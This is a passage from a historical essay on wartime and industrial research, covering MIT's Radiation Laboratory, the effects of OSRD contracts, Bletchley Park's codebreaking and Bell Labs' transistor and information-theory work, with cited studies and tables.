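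The physicists then put the equipment in a truck, intending to use it only for further research. In February 1942 the Army tested it in Virginia with an electronic computer from Bell Labs that predicted where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The radar's probable error was about 0.06 degrees in direction, or five metres at five kilometres. On 2 April the Army ordered 1,256 sets and named the design SCR-584. Manufacturers eventually built nearly 1,700.

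Its greatest defensive success came more than two years later. In June 1944 Germany began to launch V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless jet aircraft, at London. At first, fighters and balloons did more than guns to stop them. In mid-July commanders moved improved gun batteries to the coast, and over the next six weeks the guns destroyed 1,286 flying bombs. On the last day of the main attack, the guns shot down 68 of the 104 bombs detected.

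The shells contained a proximity fuze, a tiny radio device that set them off near the target. Bonvillian credits the fuze to the Radiation Laboratory, but a group at Johns Hopkins University developed it. The guns improved because of the radar, the computer, the fuze and the move to the coast, and nobody can say how many of the 1,286 were due to the radar.

### Ability, scale and method

Ten people who worked at the laboratory won Nobel Prizes (Bonvillian says 11), and five of them were among its first twenty staff. The total makes the laboratory look slightly better than it was, since one winner was a part-time consultant and another, Paul Samuelson, won for economics. The prizes are mostly explained by Lawrence's recruiting from the best physics departments in the country. But the work also helped at least one winner, Edward Purcell. His wartime radar research led to his prize-winning work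 on nuclear magnetic resonance, a way of studying atomic nuclei with radio waves.

Luis Alvarez, another of the laureates, is the best evidence that individual ability mattered. After he watched the gun radar follow an aircraft, he realized that tracking that precise could guide a pilot down through fog. Crews made more than 2,000 blind landings with the resulting system. He also conceived a long-range early-warning radar, with a new kind of antenna that his colleagues later adapted for bombing.

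His early-warning radar still depended on other people to build and use it. General Electric could not deliver sets before 1945, so the laboratory built five by hand, the only ones available during the war. One reached the Pacific island of Saipan, but local commanders showed little interest and left it in crates for months. Japanese aircraft then flew under the older radar and destroyed eleven bombers.

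The results of other projects also varied widely, although the same laboratory ran them.

| System | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loran | Long-range navigation for ships and aircraft | 70 stations covering about 30% of the Earth's surface |
| H2X | Bombing through cloud | Wide use from late 1943, but bombs typically fell about two miles off target |
| Airborne fire control | Aiming an aircraft's guns automatically | No significant use in combat |
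| Cadillac | Airborne radar to detect low-flying aircraft beyond a ship's horizon | First delivery in March 1945, too late to affect the war |

Like the SCR-584, the laboratory's fire-control project for aircraft tried to aim guns automatically, but it failed. The laboratory's own review blamed this partly on overambitious designs and on the division of responsibility between radar and gunsight developers in separate parts of the government's research organization. The head of the airborne division blamed much of H2X's inaccuracy on poor operator training.

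Large numbers helped some projects more than others. The Loran group had only 73 people, while Cadillac at its peak took about a fifth of all technical staff time. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that small teams more often produced work that displaced earlier ideas, while large teams more often developed existing ones. Its measure counts how often later work cites a paper without also citing that paper's sources. Critics object that the measure is sensitive to the length of reference lists, which has changed over time along with team size.

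Germany had built the most sophisticated radar of the 1930s. The Department of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) says that competition and poor communication among too many agencies and research programmes held back the German effort, while Britain benefited from central direction. This supports the case for good organization, but Germany also lacked a strong microwave source when the Americans received theirs, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

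The American effort was spread over many places. DuBridge (1946), in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, described it as a joint enterprise with British, Army, Navy and industrial laboratories. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy adds that it was often hard to say which laboratory was mainly responsible for a given radar set. The recruits' ability probably explains much of the progress of early 1941, when about thirty physicists built working radar in an unfamiliar field. It explains less of the output from 1942 onwards, which needed factories, test aircraft and thousands of staff. Neither stage could have begun when it did without the magnetron.

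### Lasting effects of wartime research contracts

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency Bush directed, paid for the Radiation Laboratory and for research at hundreds of other universities and companies. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of all 2,254 of its contracts and the patents that resulted. They then followed American patenting from 1930 to 1970 in "clusters", each consisting of one technology in one county. Their main equation has this form:

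ln(patents in year t) = βₜ · ln(OSRD share) + cluster + year + error

The OSRD share is the fraction of a cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that the agency funded. As in Waldinger's equation for German scientists, the other terms control for lasting differences between clusters and for nationwide changes, so βₜ measures how strongly patenting in a given year is associated with the OSRD share.

Before 1940, patenting moved in parallel in clusters with high and low OSRD shares. Afterwards, a cluster with twice the OSRD share had 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels. The patents of firms and inventors who had taken part in the war effort do not explain the rise. Gross and Sampat attribute it to clusters that kept growing by themselves, as new firms and inventors gathered where others already worked.

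The OSRD wanted good results quickly, so it may have favoured places and technologies that were about to flourish anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects for their military value, with little thought for post-war markets, and the parallel trends before 1940 support this claim. They concede that their method measures a widening gap between clusters, and that part of this gap may come from inventors moving.

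The method could also miss benefits that spread everywhere. Rabi worried that after the war only Bell Labs would know the new technology, so about 250 of the laboratory's staff stayed on to write it up in 28 volumes, which engineers in any county could use. Gross and Sampat found that American patenting pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies the OSRD had funded, which suggests a national gain. But their foreign comparison uses Britain and France, which the war had damaged far more than the United States.

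Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Radiation Laboratory was based, changed more than almost any other county. The OSRD funded almost half of its communications patents from 1941 to 1948. Communications patenting there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to its prewar level, and by 1965 was more than ten times that level. But MIT kept receiving military money, and in the early 1950s it set up Lincoln Laboratory to work on air defence, so the wartime contracts do not explain all of the county's growth. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that growth was concentrated in counties that already patented heavily. Wartime research seems to have strengthened existing centres more than it created new ones.

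## What did Bletchley Park owe to its machines and staff?

Bletchley Park, a country house about 50 miles north of London, was the wartime home of the Government Code and Cypher School, the British agency that read other countries' secret messages. Like the radar physicists at MIT, its codebreakers built on another country's earlier work, and their ideas needed factories and thousands of staff before the armed forces gained much from them. Their best-known targets were two German cipher machines, Enigma and Lorenz.

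### How Enigma worked

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped some pairs of letters, and then through three rotors, each of which substituted one letter for another. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and plugboard by a different path to light the lamp for the enciphered letter. At least one rotor turned with every key press, so the same letter could come out differently each time. A radio operator sent the result in Morse code, and the receiver typed it into a machine set the same way to recover the message.

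Both operators needed the same key, a set of choices that usually changed every day.

| Choice | Calculation | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Three rotors out of five, in order | 5 × 4 × 3 | 60 |
| Starting positions of the three rotors | 26 × 26 × 26 | 17,576 |
| All rotor settings | 60 × 17,576 | 1,054,560 |
| Ten pairs of letters swapped on the plugboard | 26! ÷ (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) | about 150 trillion |
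| All settings | 1,054,560 × 150 trillion | about 159 quintillion |

The plugboard formula counts every possible order of the alphabet, then divides by the number of rearrangements that make no difference, such as swapping the two ends of a cable. *Behind the veil of secrecy* (McKay, 2020) gives the same total. Trying every setting at a billion a second would take about 5,000 years.

### The Polish codebreakers

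Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish army's Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the military Enigma in late 1932 without having seen one. He had some German keys that a spy had sold to the French. He and two other mathematicians, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, read German messages for most of the next six years, and in 1938 he designed a machine called the *bomba* to search for Enigma settings.

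In December 1938 the Germans gave their operators five rotors to choose from instead of three, which raised the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles soon worked out the wiring of the new rotors, but they needed about ten times as many machines and could not afford them. The same three mathematicians, using the same methods, could no longer read most of the traffic. In July 1939 they gave their results to the British and French.

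The British learned from the Poles how Enigma worked and what kind of people to hire. According to New Electronics' *Bletchley Park*, Alastair Denniston, the head of the Code and Cypher School, had relied on classicists but followed the Polish example and looked for mathematicians.

The new recruits first broke Enigma by hand, using German mistakes. John Herivel, who was 21, imagined that a tired or lazy operator would set up his machine in the morning and leave the rotors almost where they were, so that his first message would reveal part of the day's key. For a short time after May 1940, this was one of the main ways to break the air force cipher.

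### How the bombe set the plugboard aside

The Polish bomba relied on the Germans enciphering part of each message's setting twice, which most German operators stopped doing in May 1940. Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, designed the bombe, which instead worked from a "crib", a guess at some of the words in a message. Military messages were full of stock phrases, which helped codebreakers guess. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so they could reject any position where the crib and the cipher had the same letter in the same place.

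If the guess is WETTER, German for "weather", and the enciphered letters are KTRBNE, then E becomes T in the second position, T becomes R in the third, and R becomes E in the sixth. These three steps form a loop.

Now choose one of the 1,054,560 rotor settings and guess that the plugboard swaps E with G. At the second letter, the rotors turn G into some other letter, say Q, so the plugboard must swap T with Q. At the third letter, the rotors turn Q into, say, M, so it must swap R with M. At the sixth letter, the rotors must turn M back into G. If they give anything else, the plugboard would have to swap E with two different letters, which is impossible. In symbols, if P(E) is the letter swapped with E, and S₂, S₃ and S₆ are the effects of the rotors and reflector at the three positions,

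P(E) = S₆(S₃(S₂(P(E)))).

The other plugboard connections do not appear in this equation. For each rotor setting, E has only 26 possible partners (counting E itself, if it has no cable), so the search falls from 159 quintillion cases to about 27 million.

One loop is not enough, because each wrong guess has about a 1 in 26 chance of passing by luck, and with 26 guesses one will usually survive. With three loops through the same letter, only about one wrong rotor setting in 676 passes, which leaves about 1,560 to check by hand. But many cribs had fewer loops. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, saw that the bombe could use the fact that plugboard swaps work both ways. If E is swapped with G, then G is swapped with E, so each deduction about one letter also gives information about another. His addition let the bombe eliminate far more settings with shorter cribs.

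No number of clerks or machines could have replaced these ideas, which cut the search by a factor of trillions. But checking one rotor order still took about 20 minutes, or 20 hours for all 60 one after another, and the Germans at one time had about fifty different Enigma keys in use. Turing reportedly said in 1940 that ten machines would be enough to keep Enigma broken. Haigh and Priestley say in *Contextualizing Colossus* (2020) that doing so took hundreds of machines and thousands of workers. Harold Keen, chief engineer of the British Tabulating Machine Company, adapted the design so that his firm could manufacture it.

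### From a radio signal to an intelligence report

The work was done in stages, and a delay at any stage delayed the intelligence. Operators at listening stations wrote down the Morse signals and sent them to Bletchley by teleprinter or motorcycle. Codebreakers in Hut 6 (army and air force) and Hut 8 (navy) chose cribs and looked for the day's key, while members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens, ran the bombes. Typists then used the key to decipher that day's messages. Staff in Hut 3 and Hut 4 translated and interpreted them, then passed the results to commanders under the codename Ultra.

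The British also had to use the results without revealing their source. Before attacking a supply ship that Ultra had located in the Mediterranean, they sent an aircraft or submarine to be seen finding it. Hinsley (1993), in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, says the enemy therefore believed that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25. Harry Hinsley had worked at Bletchley as a young man and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

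He says the staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944. Estimates of the later peak range from about 9,000 to 10,000. Lamont (2012), in *From Bletchley Park to NICE*, reports that three-quarters of the staff were women. Most of the women operated machines, typed, kept indexes or translated, and few were senior codebreakers.

Recruitment for the senior jobs was informal. *Bombes, Cribs and Colossi*, in the London Review of Books, describes Oxford and Cambridge tutors asking students whether they would like to do secret work, and interviewers asking whether they played chess or did crosswords. By 1943 the staff included six mathematicians who were, or later became, Fellows of the Royal Society. Recruiting through friends found very able people quickly, but it must have missed many others without such connections.

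Historians disagree about how well Bletchley Park was run. In 1943 its deputy head, Nigel de Grey, wrote that anyone who proposed such an organization would be sent to an asylum. Civilians and members of each armed service worked side by side under different rules and answered to two sets of superiors. The organizational theorist Christopher Grey finds in *Decoding Organization* that the work became much more like factory work between 1940 and 1942. Christopher Smith argues in *The Hidden History of Bletchley Park* that it ended up as a regimented and fairly typical wartime institution. Bletchley could be both disorderly and regimented because finding a new way into a cipher and processing thousands of messages a day are different kinds of work.

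Bletchley was also strictly divided for security, and most people knew little beyond their own section. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the scientific staff could hear about the whole project at the weekly colloquium. Bletchley's success suggests that this openness matters less when the work consists of separate steps, each with a clear product.

### The letter to Churchill

On 21 October 1941 Turing, Welchman and their colleagues Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry bypassed their superiors and wrote to the Prime Minister, Winston Churchill, who had recently visited Bletchley Park. They told him they had plenty of bombes but not enough people. *Letter to Winston Churchill* (Turing, Welchman and colleagues, 2004) reprints the text.

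| Shortage | Effect | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks for the punched-card machines | No night shift, so naval keys came at least 12 hours late every day | About 20 untrained women clerks |
| Typists in Hut 6 | Some Middle East messages had gone undeciphered since May | About 20 trained typists |
| Wrens to test the bombes' results | Codebreakers did the testing themselves | The Wrens promised in July |

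A shortage of about forty people in ordinary jobs was therefore holding back one of the best groups of mathematicians in Britain. The four men wanted more staff, so they had reason to stress the harm, but their claims were specific enough for an official to check.

Milner-Barry took the letter to Downing Street by taxi. Churchill ordered his chief military assistant, General Ismay, to "make sure they have all they want on extreme priority". According to The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill’s help from Bletchley Park*, Ismay reported on 18 November that labour was arriving very rapidly. Milner-Barry recalled in 1986 that the staff shortages eased and the bombes came faster almost from that day.

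### The loss of the U-boat cipher in 1942

Hut 8 began reading naval Enigma regularly in June 1941, with the help of captured documents. Hinsley could not do the mathematics, but he knew what Turing needed and helped the navy plan the captures. The Admiralty used the decrypts to send convoys around the waiting U-boats. Hinsley (1992) says U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941 and an average of 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Losses fell partly because Germany moved U-boats to the Mediterranean.

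In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began to use an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Hut 8 could not read their messages until December. Its staff were as able as before, and had even worked out the new rotor's wiring in advance, after a U-boat used it early by mistake. But Haigh and Priestley estimate that the change increased the work of finding a key about fiftyfold, and the existing bombes were too slow. The Germans had also changed the code book for weather reports, which had been a good source of cribs.

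British engineers tried to build a faster bombe attachment, nicknamed Cobra, with a high-speed drum and an electronic sensing unit. The physicist Charles Wynn-Williams designed the sensing unit, but the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers thought his own version was better. The drum did not work well enough to test either unit, so neither man could show that his was better. The argument dragged on into 1943, so these talented engineers, like the codebreakers, could not end the blackout quickly.

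Captured documents let Bletchley Park read U-boat messages again. In October 1942 British sailors boarded U-559, a U-boat sinking in the Mediterranean, and two of them drowned while retrieving its papers, which included the new weather code book. With this book, the codebreakers could again guess the text of weather reports. U-boats sent these reports with the fourth rotor in a position where it had no effect, so that shore stations with three-rotor machines could read them. The old bombes could therefore find the settings of the other three rotors, leaving only 26 positions of the fourth to try.

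From 1943 the US Navy also had fast four-rotor bombes, and the National Cash Register company in Ohio eventually built more than a hundred of them. These machines took over most of the work on the U-boat cipher.

The blackout is a useful test of how much Bletchley owed to its machines, because the same people succeeded before and after it, but Hut 8 also lost its cribs at about the same time, so the machines' share can't be isolated. The blackout's effect on the war is hard to measure. Through much of 1942 the U-boats hunted off the American coast, where few ships sailed in convoys that the Admiralty could have rerouted. Losses rose sharply when the U-boats returned to the Atlantic convoy routes that autumn, then fell after the December breakthrough. But by March 1943 there were too many U-boats to avoid, and losses rose again even though Bletchley was reading much of their traffic. Hinsley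 partly credits long-range aircraft, radar and stronger escorts for the defeat of the U-boats that May.

### Colossus and the Lorenz cipher

The German high command enciphered its most important radio messages with a teleprinter attachment made by the Lorenz company. The British called the cipher "Tunny". A teleprinter represents each letter by five pulses or gaps, written here as ones and zeros. Copeland explains in *Colossus* that the machine added a letter of "key" to each letter of the message, giving 0 wherever the two digits matched and 1 wherever they differed. M (00111) plus N (00110) gives T (00001). Adding N again turns T back into M, so the receiver could recover the message by adding the same key.

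In August 1941 an operator sent a long message twice with the same key and slightly different wording. Adding the two versions cancelled the key, and John Tiltman, an experienced army codebreaker, worked out both texts, which gave him about 4,000 letters of the key. Bill Tutte, a young Cambridge mathematician, looked for repeating patterns in it. He and his colleagues worked out that the cipher machine had twelve wheels and how they moved, although nobody at Bletchley had seen the machine. This achievement of individual ability was as impressive as Turing's and needed little more than paper.

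The codebreakers then relied on operators' careless mistakes until the Germans tightened their procedures in late 1942. Within weeks Tutte found a method that did not need them. Five of the wheels, the chi wheels, had about 22 million possible starting positions, but Tutte could test the first two alone, which had 41 × 31 = 1,271. Another group of wheels sometimes stood still, so comparing each letter with the next cancelled much of their effect. When the first two chi wheels were in the right position, a certain combination of digits then came out as 0 about 55% of the time, instead of 50%.

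In a message of 5,000 letters, that means about 2,750 zeros instead of 2,500. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance. But finding it meant about 6.4 million comparisons, which would take a person more than two months at one per second.

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician who had taught Turing, proposed machines to do the counting. He started with two engineers, 16 Wrens and, according to the records, "one cryptographer", who may have been Newman himself. His first machine compared two loops of paper tape, one with the message and one with the wheel patterns, but the loops were hard to keep in step at high speed.

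Flowers had learned from his telephone research at the Post Office that electronic valves were reliable if left switched on. He proposed producing the wheel patterns electronically, so that only the message needed a tape. The resulting machine, Colossus, began work at Bletchley in early 1944. It read 5,000 letters a second, so it could make all 1,271 passes through a 5,000-letter message in about 21 minutes. By April 1945, ten Colossus machines were running day and night.

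Haigh and Priestley show that managers at both Bletchley and the Post Office supported Flowers's work on Colossus, contrary to the popular story that he built it at his own expense while Bletchley's managers ignored him. In February 1943 Ismay authorized the Post Office to give the work every facility. Flowers also had a research group of about fifty people with years of experience in switching and electronics. Copeland's description of Colossus as Flowers's "brainchild" is compatible with this official support, which did not supply the design. Turing, whose 1936 paper described a universal computing machine in theory, had little to do with Colossus. An earlier paper, *Colossus and Programmability* (Haigh and Priestley, 2018), argues that Colossus was not a programmable computer, although people often call it one.

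Mechanization had limits too. Hinsley points out that Bletchley could not read the new code books that the Italian armed forces introduced in 1940, although it broke their machine cipher within months.

### How far did Bletchley shorten the war?

Hinsley concluded in 1993 that Ultra had shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He thought the Allies would eventually have won without it, because the Soviet Union and the United States were strong enough to defeat Germany. But without Ultra, he argued, the German general Erwin Rommel would probably have taken Egypt in 1942, delaying the Allied conquest of North Africa by at least a year, and U-boats would have sunk more of the shipping needed to invade France. The Allies could then not have landed in Normandy until 1946 or later, against stronger defences and new German weapons.

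Each step is plausible, but the total depends on all of them. Hinsley called this kind of reasoning difficult, not to say "dubious". He also gave lower figures at times. According to the British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, he thought the war would have lasted at least one year longer without Ultra, and perhaps two.

John Ferris, who wrote the authorized history of GCHQ, the successor to the Code and Cypher School, told the BBC that Bletchley was "not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is" (*Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*). He thinks it hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as earlier estimates claimed. He also says Germany had the advantage in codebreaking early in the war because Britain protected its own messages badly.

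Intelligence also helped only when the armed forces could act on it. Ultra gave the British the German plan to invade Crete in 1941, but they still lost the island.

The atomic bomb seriously weakens the longer estimates. Los Alamos did not depend on Ultra, so the United States would still have had bombs in August 1945. When someone in the audience raised this, Hinsley agreed that the Allies might well have used one on Germany, but thought this too speculative to include. If the Allies had done so, the war in Europe might have ended within about a year of its actual end. Soviet armies might also have reached Berlin without a landing in Normandy, though more slowly.

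Hinsley's estimate that Ultra shortened the war by two to four years covers the whole operation, including the captured code books, the American bombes and the work of thousands of clerks and operators. Most of Ultra's value depended on the codebreakers' ability, but the estimate does not measure what they would have achieved without the code books, machines and staff.

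## Why was Bell Labs so productive?

Unlike the wartime laboratories, Bell Labs belonged to a company and spent almost sixty years on one task, improving the American telephone network. Its owner, AT&T, ran most of that network as a regulated monopoly. The company first needed physicists around 1910, when it wanted a telephone line from New York to San Francisco but had no good way to amplify the signal along the route. As Hoddeson recounts in *The roots of solid-state research at Bell Labs*, it hired Harold Arnold, a student of the Chicago physicist Robert Millikan, who improved the vacuum tube until it could amplify the signal well enough. The line opened in 1915. In 1925 AT&T turned the engineering department of Western Electric, its manufacturing company, into a separate firm, Bell Telephone Laboratories.

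Most Bell Labs employees developed equipment for the telephone system or the armed forces. Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, puts the staff at about 15,000 in the late 1960s and 25,000 in the early 1980s, when the budget reached $2 billion a year. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, counted about 500 researchers among 11,000 employees, or under 5%. Noll (2015), a former employee, says in his history *Memories* that the research department had about 6% of the staff. He puts research at about 12% of the budget, a larger share because some development departments also did research. At 6%, a staff of 15,000 would include about 900 people in the research department. The development side also produced famous inventions, including communication satellites and the cellular telephone system.

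### The transistor

Mervin Kelly, who became director of research in 1936, had previously run the department that worked on vacuum tubes. Tubes could amplify weak signals, but they were large, costly and fragile, and they wore out. Kelly came to believe that a solid material might amplify signals too if physicists understood solids better. He hired William Shockley from MIT and placed him with a few other young physicists who could work on whatever they liked. About ten of the staff met every week for more than four years to study the new quantum theory of solids developed by Heisenberg, Pauli and others. Some had already begun to teach themselves quantum physics after 1932, when the Depression led the company to cut the working week from five and a half days to four.

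Semiconductors, such as germanium and silicon, conduct electricity less well than metals. Negatively charged electrons carry current through them, and so do "holes", gaps left by missing electrons, which move and behave like positive charges. Adding a trace of another element produces a crystal in which mostly electrons (n-type) or mostly holes (p-type) carry the current. Where the two types meet, at a p-n junction, current passes much more easily in one direction than in the other.

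In 1940 the Bell metallurgists Jack Scaff and Henry Theurer made the first silicon p-n junction while cooling ingots for Russell Ohl, a radio researcher who wanted purer silicon. The junction produced such a large voltage under ordinary room light that Walter Brattain, who had studied semiconductors for years, suspected a practical joke. Wartime radar receivers then needed good crystal detectors, so teams at Bell and Purdue University learned to make very pure germanium and silicon and to add impurities in exact amounts.

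In January 1945 Bell's management authorized a group in which physicists, chemists and metallurgists would study solids together. Kelly had wanted such a group since the 1930s, so he could not have copied the idea from Los Alamos or the Radiation Laboratory. Shockley and the chemist Stanley Morgan led the group. Its budget of about half a million dollars a year was enough for 20 to 30 scientists, probably fewer than half of whom worked on semiconductors. John Bardeen, a former graduate student of Eugene Wigner's at Princeton, joined in 1945.

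Shockley first planned to apply an electric field to a piece of semiconductor without touching it. He calculated that the field would change the number of free electrons inside, and therefore the current, so that a weak signal could control a stronger one. Experiments in 1946 and 1947 produced about a thousandth of the effect he had predicted, and sometimes the effect was in the opposite direction. Bardeen proposed that the field was acting on electrons trapped at the surface, which could not carry current, and he and Brattain began experiments to test the idea.

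In December 1947 Bardeen and Brattain placed two metal contacts close together on a germanium crystal, each in a circuit with its own battery. Connecting the first battery increased the current in the second circuit, so the device amplified. According to Nelson, they had not designed the experiment to produce this result. The best explanation was that the first contact sent holes into the n-type germanium, which has few of its own, and that these travelled to the second contact. A theory published in 1931 implied that every semiconductor contains a few carriers of the less common type, but physicists had ignored these carriers.

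Shockley now saw that these carriers could work in a simpler device, the junction transistor, which has a thin p-type layer between two n-type regions. A small voltage between the first region and the thin layer lets electrons into the layer, and most of them cross into the second region. A slight change in that voltage produces a larger change in the output. Bardeen and Brattain had found the first transistor partly by accident, but Shockley worked out the junction transistor on paper before anyone built it.

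Making usable transistors took much longer. The first ones were so delicate that their performance might change if somebody slammed a door. In 1948 Bell set up a separate development group, and by 1950 it had more people than the research side. Bell's metallurgists learned to pull single crystals from molten germanium and to purify the metal by zone refining. Reliable junction transistors date from 1951. In March 1955 Morris Tanenbaum made a promising silicon transistor and wrote in his notebook that it "should be a cinch to make". Nelson says Bell spent more on turning the transistor into a product than on the research that led to it.

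The research itself was cheap. Nelson thinks that about thirteen people played a major part, and the whole solid-state group had spent only about $1 million by the end of 1947, compared with $74 million at Los Alamos. The $1 million excludes the wartime work on crystals, without which Bardeen and Brattain could not have done their experiment.

Other groups had similar crystals. Nelson thinks the Purdue group might have invented the transistor. In 1948 two German physicists working near Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built a device much like Bell's first transistor. Without Bell, someone else would probably have made a transistor within a year or two. The junction design might have taken longer, because Shockley developed its theory partly to build an amplifier, and someone without that aim might not have noticed that the theory described one.

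According to Nelson, "teamwork" meant that people worked near one another and could drop what they were doing to help with a colleague's problem, though he admits that he found few specific examples of such help. Nobody assigned tasks or set a schedule, and the early project reports do not mention amplifiers. A strict plan would have prevented people from helping one another in this way. This sounds like the interaction that Waldinger failed to detect among German professors, but here several people were trying to explain the same failed experiment.

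### Shannon and information theory

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948, the year Bell announced the transistor. Unlike the transistor, his theory required no crystals or team. He asked how much information a noisy channel, such as a telephone line, can carry.

Shannon measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in each message is

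H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin gives one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives only about 0.47, because the result is easier to predict. One could therefore record a thousand tosses of the biased coin with about 470 ones and zeros.

Shannon then showed that every channel has a maximum rate, its capacity. For a line that carries a range of frequencies W, with signal power S and random noise N,

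C = W · log₂(1 + S/N).

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 cycles a second and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 30,000 bits a second. A suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, but not above it. Engineers had generally assumed that they could reduce errors only by sending more and more slowly. Shannon proved that such codes exist but did not show how to build practical ones, and engineers took decades to come close to his limit.

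Bell contributed less to Shannon's information theory than to the transistor. It paid Shannon and gave him time, and two of its engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, had studied the limits of transmission in the 1920s. Gertner points out that other telephone companies did not fund mathematicians of this kind. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, developed a similar measure of information at about the same time, but he did not reach Shannon's result about codes. Shannon's work therefore fits an explanation based on individual ability and freedom, while the transistor also needed metallurgists, purified materials and factories.

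### Ability, useful problems and secure money

Part of Bell's success clearly came from hiring exceptional scientists. Kelly recruited physicists during the Depression, when few universities or companies had money to hire. Shockley recalled that he had to accept Kelly's offer on the spot. Others hired in those years later worked on the solar cell and the first communications satellites. Bardeen left for the University of Illinois in 1951 and won a second Nobel Prize for his research there on superconductivity, so he evidently did not need Bell Labs to do great work. Gertner counts 11 Nobel Prizes for Bell Labs scientists, but Noll notes that some of them began or finished the research elsewhere.

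According to Nelson, Bell's salaries were not especially high for an industrial laboratory, but its scientists could publish, keep in touch with universities and largely choose their own problems. Many would not have worked for any other company. These conditions therefore helped Bell recruit good people, and a rival could not have hired the same people simply by paying more.

Arno Penzias, one of the Nobel laureates, told Gertner that Bell Labs was a "problem-rich environment". The telephone system constantly needed cheaper cables, better switches and stronger amplifiers. The telephone company could manufacture and install them, so a good solution could go into use across the country.

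This also limited what people could study. Managers hired scientists whose interests matched the company's, reviewed their work every year and moved those who produced little. At Bell Labs, Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from the Milky Way, which started radio astronomy, but his managers later asked him to change his line of research, which a university might have let him continue.

AT&T's monopoly made it easier to wait for results. Bell engineers first thought of a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s but did not test one until the late 1970s. Funding was not automatic, though. According to Pierce's memoir *Mervin Joe Kelly*, Kelly twice offered AT&T his resignation because it was underfunding important work, and he got the funds both times. Money also did not guarantee good choices. The Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, cost more than $500 million to develop, about a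 thousand times the solid-state group's yearly budget before allowing for inflation, and customers did not want it.

There is less evidence about the effect of putting everyone in one building. Kelly designed the laboratory at Murray Hill, New Jersey, with departments spread apart so that people would have to walk past one another, and Nelson thought it was important that researchers worked in the same building as development engineers. Both ideas seem plausible, but nobody compared Murray Hill with a similar laboratory laid out differently. Kelly also didn't put everyone in one building. From 1943 he planned branch laboratories at Western Electric's factories so that engineers could work beside the people making the equipment.

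### Free licences in 1956

Two antitrust cases suddenly changed Bell's circumstances, which makes them better evidence than the memories of former staff. The first ended in 1956, when AT&T agreed to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications and to let anyone use its existing patents without royalties.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared how later inventions drew on Bell's patents, which had become free, and on similar patents owned by other companies, which had not. According to AcaWiki, a website of research summaries, they counted the citations each patent received from later patents over the next five years. In an earlier version of the study (2017), they found a 17% rise in later inventions that built on Bell's patents, mainly from young and small companies. The published version reports that the rise lasted,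 but occurred only outside telecommunications.

The match has to capture how promising each patent was in 1956, which is hard for something as new as the transistor. If Bell's patents were about to become unusually useful anyway, the estimate is too high. But the difference between fields suggests that free access to ideas helped only where inventors could also sell what they made. A small company could use a Bell patent to make a new product for its own customers. It had much less reason to invent better telephone equipment, because AT&T's local companies bought mainly from Western Electric.

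The result also means that Bell shares the credit for the value of its discoveries. Its research was worth more to the country than to AT&T, which could not use all of it, but small companies, many of them new, did part of the work that made it so valuable. Patents had previously held back some of that work.

### The breakup of 1984

In 1974 the Department of Justice accused AT&T of using its control of local telephone lines to shut out rival equipment makers and long-distance companies. AT&T settled in January 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies two years later. It kept Western Electric, the long-distance business and most of Bell Labs. Some of the Labs' staff moved to a new laboratory owned by the local companies.

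In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) treated the breakup as a natural experiment. They compared 232 narrow technology groups in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, before the case began, with 6,144 other groups in the same broader classes. Patenting in the two sets moved together from 1970 until the settlement, then grew faster in Bell's fields.

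They needed another method for Bell itself, since there was only one such company. They built a "synthetic" Bell, a weighted average of other companies chosen so that its patenting closely matched Bell's until 1981. For the total number of patents, the best match was 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. They then compared the real Bell and its successor companies with this average.

| Yearly patents, 1982–1990 | Comparison | Change |
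|---|---|---|
| All American inventors, in Bell's fields | Neighbouring technologies | +19% (95% range 7% to 31%) |
| American inventors outside Bell, in Bell's fields | Neighbouring technologies | +21% (8% to 34%) |
| Bell and its successors, all patents | Synthetic Bell | −24%, or 107 fewer |
| Bell and its successors, top 10% by citations | Synthetic Bell, with different weights | +37%, or 16 more |

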